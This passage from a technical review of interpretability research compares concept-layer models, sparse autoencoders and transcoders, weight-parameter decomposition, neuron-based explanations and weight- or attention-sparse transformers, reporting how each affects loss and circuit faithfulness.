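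Other results from Guide Labs suggest that the residual is less important. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design in which the residual did not feed the output. Its benchmark scores during training nearly matched those of standard models at three sizes. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the finished model, reported that deleting the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

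The second result is easier to reconcile with the experiment. Steerling-8B had trained with parts of the residual missing, so it had learned to work without them, and a benchmark answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it get worse. The earlier design is more puzzling. It may have stored its unlabelled concepts without compression, in which case they could have held most of the information the residual holds now.

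None of these experiments removed the unlabelled concepts, so it is still unknown how much less accurately the model would predict text from the named concepts alone. The only test that varied the number of concepts raised the unlabelled ones from 101,196 to 168,660, with no measurable improvement in loss, benchmark scores or interpretability. This suggests that the first 100,000 were enough at that size, but only weakly, because the residual could supply whatever a shorter list left out.

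### Whether the concepts do causal work

A short forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, compares the module to a sparse dictionary placed just before the output layer. Its author suspects that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable without giving the concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The author reports no experiment and asks specialists for their opinion.

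The concepts affect the model's output, but only at the last step. Deleting the "football" term and leaving the others alone lowers the score for "goal" by exactly 1.8. However, the earlier layers may already have selected "goal" by the time the module detects "football", and editing the concept doesn't change the computation that led to the word. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

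One of their experiments suggests that the model's performance depends little on what the concepts mean. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name. When the true labels continued to replace half of the model's estimates, the average rating rose to about 3.7. When the labels were phased out early, it stalled near 2.6. The loss and benchmark scores were the same in both cases. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the match with the names improves mainly with more training text, while larger models are better at detecting concepts.

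Steering is a more direct test. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's list of numbers to the hidden states in several layers and checked whether the generated text expressed the concept. After the main training run, steering produced text that expressed the concept more strongly than text produced by asking for it in the prompt, but the steered text was much less fluent. For about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, steering had no effect at any strength. The team then trained the model to respond to steering, which improved concept scores and fluency without lowering benchmark scores. If the model had already been using these concepts to choose its words, it should have needed less of this extra training.

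In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues, in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct Steerling-8B's medical errors by adjusting its concepts. They gave the model 400 short patient cases. Of these, 144 described a hazard that needed urgent attention, and the model caught only 51 of those hazards. For the cases written by physicians, they then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. The table compares their main setting, which switched these concepts off, with switching off random concepts.

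| Concepts switched off | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Steering did more harm than good, and the choice of concepts made no significant difference. Basu and colleagues infer that the concepts contribute very little to the model's output, and point out that 99.92% of the concept probabilities were below 0.01. However, the module is designed to be sparse. It uses 32 of its 33,732 concepts at each position, close to the 27 that make up the remaining 0.08%.

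The test is also weak because the model's answers were only slightly better than chance. It flagged about 36% of the hazards in the physicians' cases. If steering had made it answer again at random, with the same 36% chance of flagging a hazard, it would have corrected 36% of the misses and lost 64% of the correct detections. The results for random concepts are close to that. The study shows that editing these concepts didn't repair a model that lacked the skill. Testing a model that usually gets such cases right would better show whether editing its concepts can correct its remaining errors.

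## Sparse dictionaries: more features, and more layers replaced

Guide Labs planned the concept layer of Steerling-8B before training the model. In a model that is already trained, researchers have to find the parts, often by fitting a sparse dictionary to the model's activations. They can then build a replacement model by substituting the dictionary's approximation for the original activations. The rise in loss measures how much the split worsens the model's predictions. Researchers can make the split finer by adding features to the dictionary at one layer or by replacing more layers.

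The main alternative to a learned dictionary is the network's own neurons. In each transformer layer, a feed-forward block takes the activations at one token, computes a longer list of numbers (one activation per neuron), and combines them into an output that it adds to the residual stream. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of computation in a network, but not a natural unit for people to understand. Many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated, so researchers turned to dictionaries, hoping to find units that each respond to one thing.

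### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder receives a list of activations x and rebuilds it from a few features:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has one activation for each feature and is usually much longer than x, but most of its entries are zero. Each feature has a decoder vector, which is one column of W_dec. If a "dog" feature has an activation of 3, it adds three times its decoder vector to the rebuilt list.

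Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them. Training could lower this penalty without reducing the number of active features, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) prevents this by resetting every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. Another common design has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

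A transcoder uses the same equations but predicts a feed-forward block's output y from the block's input, so training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the penalty. Unlike an autoencoder, which describes the activations at one point in the network, a transcoder approximates the computation that produces them. Researchers can therefore use transcoders to trace how features in one layer contribute to features in a later one, which they call circuit tracing.

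Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders at three depths of an image generator, separately for text and images. In all six comparisons, transcoders reproduced the block's output about as well as autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly better.

### More active features and larger dictionaries

The size of a dictionary and its L0, the number of features active on each token, are separate settings. Raising L0 gives each token a fuller description, which lowers the loss. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71 nats. In the most favourable of their tests, replacing all four feed-forward blocks increased the loss by 0.23 nats with 16 active features per layer and by 0.18 nats with 32, an increase about a fifth smaller.

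The L0 needed for a given error also depends on the dictionary's design. Mazur and colleagues' image generator removes noise from a picture in several steps. At one layer, a transcoder given the current step as an extra input used 23 active features per text token, compared with 109 for the same error without that input.

A larger dictionary can also describe each token more precisely without raising L0, but it may do so through feature splitting, which replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. Suppose a network's activations are (1, 0.2) for poodles and (1, −0.2) for terriers, and the dictionary may use only one feature per token. A "dog" feature that contributes (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.04 on every dog. Separate "poodle" and "terrier" features lower the error to zero while L0 stays at 1. But if the rest of the network responds to all dogs in the same way, it never uses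 the difference these features describe. At the extreme, a dictionary with one feature for every training example would reproduce the data without revealing any general pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues checked for splitting by comparing transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors was above 0.5. They found that 57% of the smaller transcoder's features had more than one match in the larger one.

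Another check is to train the same dictionary twice from different random starting points, since a feature that reflects the network's own structure should appear both times. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) did this for one layer of Google's language model Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. The last column gives the share of all feature activations that came from features found in both runs.

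| Features in the dictionary | Features found in both runs | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

The dictionary grew about 32-fold, but the number of repeatable features only slightly more than doubled. Most of the added features depended on the random starting point. Many had barely moved from it during training, so the data had little effect on them.

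Some of the extra features are still useful to people. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of them, the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase also responded to it in the text that activated the feature most. This almost never happened with neurons. A larger dictionary can therefore contain features for finer concepts, but that doesn't show that the network uses those concepts in its computation.

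Even a very large dictionary can substantially reduce a model's accuracy when it replaces a single layer, as Gao and colleagues showed by substituting one with 16 million features into GPT-4.

### Replacing one layer or all of them

Replacing several layers puts interfaces in series, so the errors of early layers can disturb later ones. Bushnaq and colleagues give the most direct measurement of this effect. They tested transcoders under three protocols:

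- **One layer:** replace one feed-forward block at a time, leave the others alone, and average the results.
- **Clean inputs:** replace all four blocks, but give each transcoder the input that the original network would have produced.
- **Errors passed on:** replace all four blocks and give each transcoder the output of the altered layers before it.

Only the last protocol tests a replacement model that can run without the original. The researchers trained separate transcoders for each protocol, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. They always trained to match the original model's output probabilities rather than the output of each block. The table gives the added loss in nats.

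| Training protocol | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four blocks replaced) |
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (errors passed on) |
| Errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean inputs) |

The first row shows that the accuracy loss grows as more layers are replaced. If the losses from four separate replacements simply added up, the total would be between 0.52 and 0.76 nats. The measured total was between 0.56 and 0.99 nats. Each additional layer therefore added, on average, at least about as much loss as the first, though seeing how the loss grew in between would require results for two and three layers.

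Training the transcoders together reduced the added loss from replacing all four blocks to 0.32 nats, well below the sum of the losses added by four separate replacements. The later transcoders had learned to correct the earlier ones' errors, so they no longer imitated the blocks they replaced. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave them the original network's clean inputs, the added loss rose to at least 1.6 nats. Similarly, a label predictor can compensate for misread concepts.

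Transcoders trained only on inputs without errors did even worse in the opposite test. When errors passed from layer to layer, the loss more than doubled. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, showed the same pattern.

Four layers are few by current standards. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for the first 16 of the 57 layers in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that removes noise in four steps. Each of those 16 layers has separate feed-forward blocks for text and images, so they trained 32 transcoders, with 49,152 features each, and replaced all 32 blocks at once.

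They then ran the altered and original models on 512 prompts and compared the compressed lists of numbers that each model produces before turning them into a picture. The average cosine similarity between the two models' lists was 0.78, where 1 means they point in the same direction. At that similarity, even the best rescaling of one list leaves about 39% of the other's squared length unexplained. The altered model still put the right objects in roughly the right places and kept the style, but it changed textures, small objects and sharp edges.

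This is a substantial error, given that 41 layers ran unchanged. But Mazur and colleagues didn't report the similarity for smaller numbers of transcoders, so the result doesn't show how fast the error grew. The result also can't be converted into nats and compared with the language model.

Circuit tracing usually avoids the accumulated error by adding back, for each input, the difference between each block's true output and its transcoder's output. The replacement model then reproduces the original almost exactly, but part of the computation passes through these error terms, which nobody has explained. In Mazur and colleagues' simplified diagrams of how image features arise, earlier features supplied 46% of the signal and error terms another 30%. For text features, earlier features supplied 84%.

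### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Bushnaq and colleagues designed another method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to avoid both feature splitting and this kind of compensation between layers. It divides the network's own weights into parts, instead of training new functions to imitate its blocks. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each part c computes the dot product of the activations with V_c, then outputs the vector U_c multiplied by the result. The researchers allowed 38,912 parts for the 24 weight matrices in the four-layer model, excluding the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. A leftover matrix holds whatever the parts miss, so the parts and the leftover add up exactly to the original weights.

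A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each part by a strength between g and 1 and requires the model's output probabilities to stay close to the original. A part with an importance of 1 must therefore stay fully on, while changing the strength of a part with an importance of 0 should barely affect the output. Some strengths are random, and an optimisation procedure chooses others to move the output as far from the original as possible. Further penalties keep the importance values low and discourage parts that are needed often.

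Requiring the output to stay the same for any combination of the unneeded parts' strengths is stricter than requiring it to stay the same when all of them are deleted at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it by 5, so the stricter method has to count both as important.

The requirement also favors keeping one broad part over several narrow, nearly identical ones. If ten such narrow parts can each do the same job, the importance network may mark only one of them as needed. When the other nine have random strengths averaging one half, the combined output of all ten is about 5.5 times as strong as it should be.

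Extra capacity went unused. The researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the main setting, but the number used at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the loss and sparsity hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used almost every feature they had. For this small model, the division into weight parts seems to stop getting finer at a certain point, after which making more parts available neither helps nor hurts.

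There may still be more than one correct set of parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from a different random start and matched each part with its closest counterpart in the other run, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders trained on one block each. This also weakens their finding that only 2.7% of the parts in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest, because if many parts have no close match at all, few can have two.

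### What the weight parts cost

The loss depends on how many parts remain switched on. The table omits the small leftover matrix, and the table's last column gives the share of the original model's pretraining compute that each version recovers.

| Parts in use | Loss, in nats | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
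| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Rewriting the weights as thousands of parts added 0.01 nats, while keeping only the parts needed for each token added between 0.23 and 0.31. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from using few parts to explain each token, rather than from the number of parts in the model. A token used 205 parts on average, or about 2% of the roughly 10,000 in use by a looser count than the one above.

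Bushnaq and colleagues recovered between 8% and 27% with the whole model decomposed, and they compare this with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with one layer replaced. The comparison is only a rough guide because the two models differ greatly in size and training, but the whole-model result looks better.

The claim that the remaining parts are unneeded also has limits, since it means only that they rarely matter. In a search for the most damaging combination of strengths, the output probabilities diverged from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.8 nats after 80 and 25 nats after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search may not be desirable.

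The method was much more consistent than transcoders across the three protocols. Using only the needed parts in the feed-forward blocks added between 0.32 and 0.42 nats, whether the researchers altered one block, altered all four with clean inputs, or let errors pass on to later blocks. The parts come from the original weights, and training had already exposed them to many partial deletions. With clean inputs, which matched their training, transcoders with 16 active features added 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for the weight parts. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this difference as an expected trade-off for describing the original computation more faithfully.

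The stability of these results across protocols is good evidence that the parts don't depend on compensating for one another. It is weaker evidence that almost all of the increase in loss appears with the first altered block. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the table above, where keeping only the needed parts in all 24 matrices added as little as 0.23 nats. Altering fewer matrices should not increase the loss more, so the two tests probably differ in some other way that affects it.

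The two methods are difficult to compare at equal sparsity because a transcoder feature covers a whole feed-forward block, while a weight part belongs to one of the block's two matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts per module, active parts per block output, and total active parameters. The weight parts added less loss than conventionally trained transcoders by all three counts. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the final output too.

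Training the transcoders on the final output lowered their loss, but partly by trading away interpretability. The researchers showed a language model several texts that activated a feature or weight part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with the more important weight parts as with conventional transcoder features, but worse with features from transcoders trained on the final output.

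### Neurons as ready-made parts

Several studies from 2026 question whether a learned dictionary is necessary. If neurons are interpretable, dividing a network into them loses no accuracy, because the network already computes with them. Accuracy falls only when an explanation leaves some neurons out. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

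Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neurons in a replacement model. They kept only the most active neurons in each feed-forward block and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. Pruning alone did poorly, as Ameisen and colleagues had also reported in 2025. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct each block's pruned output. The corrected neurons matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the block's output less accurately.

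The result suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions. But part of the neurons' advantage may come from the correction, because it was trained directly on the final output and transcoders usually aren't. In Bushnaq and colleagues' experiments, changing only the training target made a large difference.

Many transcoder features are near copies of neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations. They also made up most of the features that reappeared when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a dictionary, except at the largest size. That layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neuron features, counting each sign separately, which is close to the 22,000 repeatable features in the million-feature dictionary.

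To see which features matter for the computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in a block's input affected the outputs of the block and the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron-like features alone. The remaining features scored about 0.05. A large dictionary may therefore add descriptive detail while most of its agreement with the block's computation comes from parts the network already had.

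### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured how ignoring weakly active neurons affects the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the experts the model had selected and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They did not change an additional expert that runs on every token, so an explanation of the model would also have to cover that expert.

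A 2.9% higher loss corresponds to about 38% less training compute on the curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted to standard autoregressive models. This conversion is rough because the curve comes from much smaller models, but it suggests a far smaller drop in accuracy than Gao and colleagues found at one layer of GPT-4.

Sparsity helps only if the remaining neurons are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. The exact share depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

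Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explain how a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a simple role. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a Gospel and to the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts.

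The strongest activations are the easiest to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as readable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably less readable across their full range. An explanation that keeps only strong activations is therefore clearer but less accurate than one that also includes weaker ones.

Larger models may learn more specific features. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that the finer distinctions are in the network's own neurons, so a narrow feature in a dictionary is not always an artefact.

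Finer neurons don't necessarily make individual predictions simpler to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

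## Weight-sparse transformers: removing connections

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from every number in the residual stream, so there are many connections to follow even when a few neurons are enough to explain a prediction. Weight-sparse training removes most of these connections by setting their weights to zero. Granularity here is the number of nonzero weights, and a finer split gives each neuron fewer inputs and outputs.

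### Training with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each ordinary training update, the method keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping two of the four weights 0.9, −0.05, −0.4 and 0.02 leaves 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. The next update still applies to the zeroed weights, so one can return if its absolute value becomes larger than that of a weight that was kept.

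Every model starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training. For the largest and sparsest models, which end with about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, it falls over the first 80%. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises as the share falls. Without that rise, reducing the share gradually brought no benefit.

The models also contain one dense component, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. These entries are easy to read, and the table means that the sparse weights do not need to store common pairs of tokens.

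### Counting the edges in a circuit

To score interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. One task is to close a string with the matching quotation mark. Another is to choose between two operations on a variable, depending on whether the code created it as a set or a string.

For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that can do the task alone. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to delete and fixes each deleted node's activation at its average over the training text. It minimizes the number of nodes at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The final score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across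 tasks, so one very large circuit doesn't dominate it.

Part of the 16-fold difference in circuit size between dense and sparse models of equal loss comes from measuring size by the number of edges. If ten nodes read from ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model with 5% as many weights has about five. Still, a circuit with fewer edges leaves a person less to inspect.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation

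The simplest circuit the team analysed has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, the component that moves information between tokens. Each token has a key and a value, and the value is the information it passes on. The token receiving information has a query, and the head gives the most weight to tokens whose keys best match that query.

The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
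2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team thinks these edges are few enough that someone could have worked out the mechanism without knowing the task. The same is not true of a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six main channels have 283 edges. The parts of that circuit that the team left out of its description have another 1,217. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

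### Loss, sparsity and total size

The team varied the number of nonzero weights and the total number of weights separately. With a fixed total, fewer nonzero weights raised the loss but made the circuits smaller. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, a larger total reduced both the loss and the size of the circuits.

The second result makes sense even though the extra weights are all zeros, because a larger matrix offers more choice about where to put the nonzero ones, and that choice stores information. With K nonzero weights among N, it stores roughly log₂(N/K) bits per nonzero weight when K is much smaller than N. Going from 1 nonzero weight in 10 to 1 in 1,000 with K fixed adds about 6.6 bits per nonzero weight but makes the model 100 times larger. Each further bit requires doubling the total number of weights again. This suggests diminishing returns, though bits of storage don't translate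 directly into loss.

The team plotted the trade-off between loss and circuit size but did not fit a formula to it. The results therefore show that removing weights from a model of fixed size raises the loss, but not at what rate, so it is unclear whether each halving of the number of weights raises the loss more than the last.

Training on more text lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits. Making the activations sparser improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size up to a point, then worsened it.

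The best number of nonzero weights also depends on how interpretability is defined. The team tested how well circuits worked when each node could take only two values, since a node that is either on or off is easier to explain. On this test, models of a given total size generally did better with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

### The compute that pays for the zeros

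Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. A dense model could therefore reach the same loss with 0.1% to 1% of the training compute. For GPT-4 with one layer rewritten by a sparse dictionary, the equivalent share of training compute was 10%, though the models are very different.

Cutting compute to a hundredth raises the loss by very roughly 32%, and cutting it to a thousandth by 51%, according to the curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted to standard models.

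Much of the compute used in training goes to handling zeros. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for dense blocks and about 60 trillion in its other units, which can skip zeros more easily. Even when zeros are skipped, the method must still calculate an update for every weight to decide which weights should return. The compute needed for training therefore depends mainly on the total size of the model, not on the number of weights it ends up using.

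How much removing connections reduces accuracy depends on whether the model can grow. If its total size is fixed, making it sparser raises the loss. If it can grow, a designer can offset this increase by making the model wider and leaving most of the added weights at zero, as far as the compute budget allows. Mixture-of-experts models also use extra parameters to offset sparsity, but they skip whole blocks of weights, which suits the hardware much better.

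In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI suggests, based on these results, that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. The research paper is more cautious. It describes weight-sparse models as unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and reports difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues list unstable training as another limitation.

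### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A small circuit is useful only if the full model computes its answer in the same way. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was modest.

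Drori then tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The algorithm can evidently build a circuit for a skill we wouldn't expect the model to have.

Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people always had different genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits almost always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun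 about 81% of the time.

Normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations before later steps use them, may explain some of these results. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so normalisation amplifies the few that remain. When Drori fixed the scales at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Barez and colleagues describe a similar loophole in softmax linear units, an earlier design that suppressed weakly active neurons. A later normalisation could amplify these neurons again, along with the unrelated concepts they represented.

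When pruning, Drori set deleted activations to zero, rather than to their averages as OpenAI did, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed around 100 nodes.

OpenAI's team also has evidence that its circuits reflect the full model. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task. The team also used the bracket circuit to predict a failure. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

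Drori's criticism applies to the pruning, not to the measured rise in loss. It does weaken the 16-fold figure, because a circuit that the full model doesn't use is a poor guide to how hard the model is to understand. A comment on Drori's post recommends deleting subsets of the unneeded nodes, chosen either at random or to do damage, much as Bushnaq and colleagues do with their weight parts. Drori wants to see whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a stricter test of this kind.

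### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They ask whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. Their procedure for each weight is:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in the text where the model's predictions change most.
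2. Show these places to a language model, which proposes up to 100 short rules, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure the share of the lost performance that returns. This share is the recovery.
4. Restore the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, and measure the same share. This is the inverse.

The score of a rule is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

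A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules too broad to be informative. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule about *import* and *from* had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, which gives a perfect score of 1.

A rule may also fit one piece of text by chance, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule on new text and then on ten separate samples. The table's last column includes only the weights that passed reliably across those samples. All figures are shares of the nonzero weights tested in the feed-forward blocks.

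| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture, grows from 1.6-fold to 6-fold under the strictest test. Roughly a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effect on the loss passed.

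Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation if the zeros are counted. That is true but not very informative, since a zero needs no explanation. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of the failing weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express, because the rules are based on nearby tokens and can't easily describe meaning. The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

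Passing the test only requires someone to say when a weight matters, not what it does. Single weights can still reveal distinctions that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for several of these weights pick out numbers with one, two or three digits.

### Removing connections after training

Training a sparse model from scratch doesn't explain an existing dense one, and ignoring the dense model's small weights isn't safe. Anthropic examined the effective connections between parts of a trained transformer and found that connections of every size included some that improved its predictions and some that made them worse. Studying only the largest connections would therefore miss some that matter and include some harmful ones.

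OpenAI's team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment on a different signal had a weaker effect.

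Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrite a trained weight matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method adjusts A and B in turn to reproduce the matrix's output on sample text, while keeping the number of nonzero entries fixed. When it replaced a single matrix, it matched the loss of transcoders while using less than 1% of the data they needed. At equal loss, its circuits also had fewer edges. Exact factorisations with dense matrices did not give the same advantage, so the small circuits depend on sparsity, not just on splitting the matrix in two.

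Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, lets small errors accumulate from layer to layer. Yan and colleagues therefore retrained the nonzero values on next-token prediction, leaving the zeros in place. They report that the method remains effective, but the retrained matrices may compensate for one another, as jointly trained transcoders do.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, remove connections between tokens rather than weights. In a standard attention head, every token receives at least a little information from every earlier one. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each of these connections that is either open or closed, and then train the model to

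minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

The researchers choose a target loss τ in advance. Training puts more emphasis on prediction when the loss is above τ and more on closing gates when it is below.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of text, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss, in nats | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, in nats | 3.50 | 2.29 |
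| Attention connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. On Madsen and colleagues' curve, the targets correspond to about 9% and 25% less training compute. This is a far smaller loss than weight-sparse training causes at equal compute. Circuits needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

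The drop in performance from sparsity alone could be somewhat larger than these figures, because the sparse models had extra training and the originals did not. In a smaller but fairer experiment, Draye and colleagues gave dense and sparse versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model the same extra training, on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its attention connections and had a similar loss. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, it scored 91.9% and 92.2%, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the dense version.

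Making a model sparse changes how it works. In GPT-2, only 40% to 50% of the most important attention heads were the same before and after. Circuits in the sparse version therefore explain that version, and a developer would have to use it in place of the original to benefit from them.

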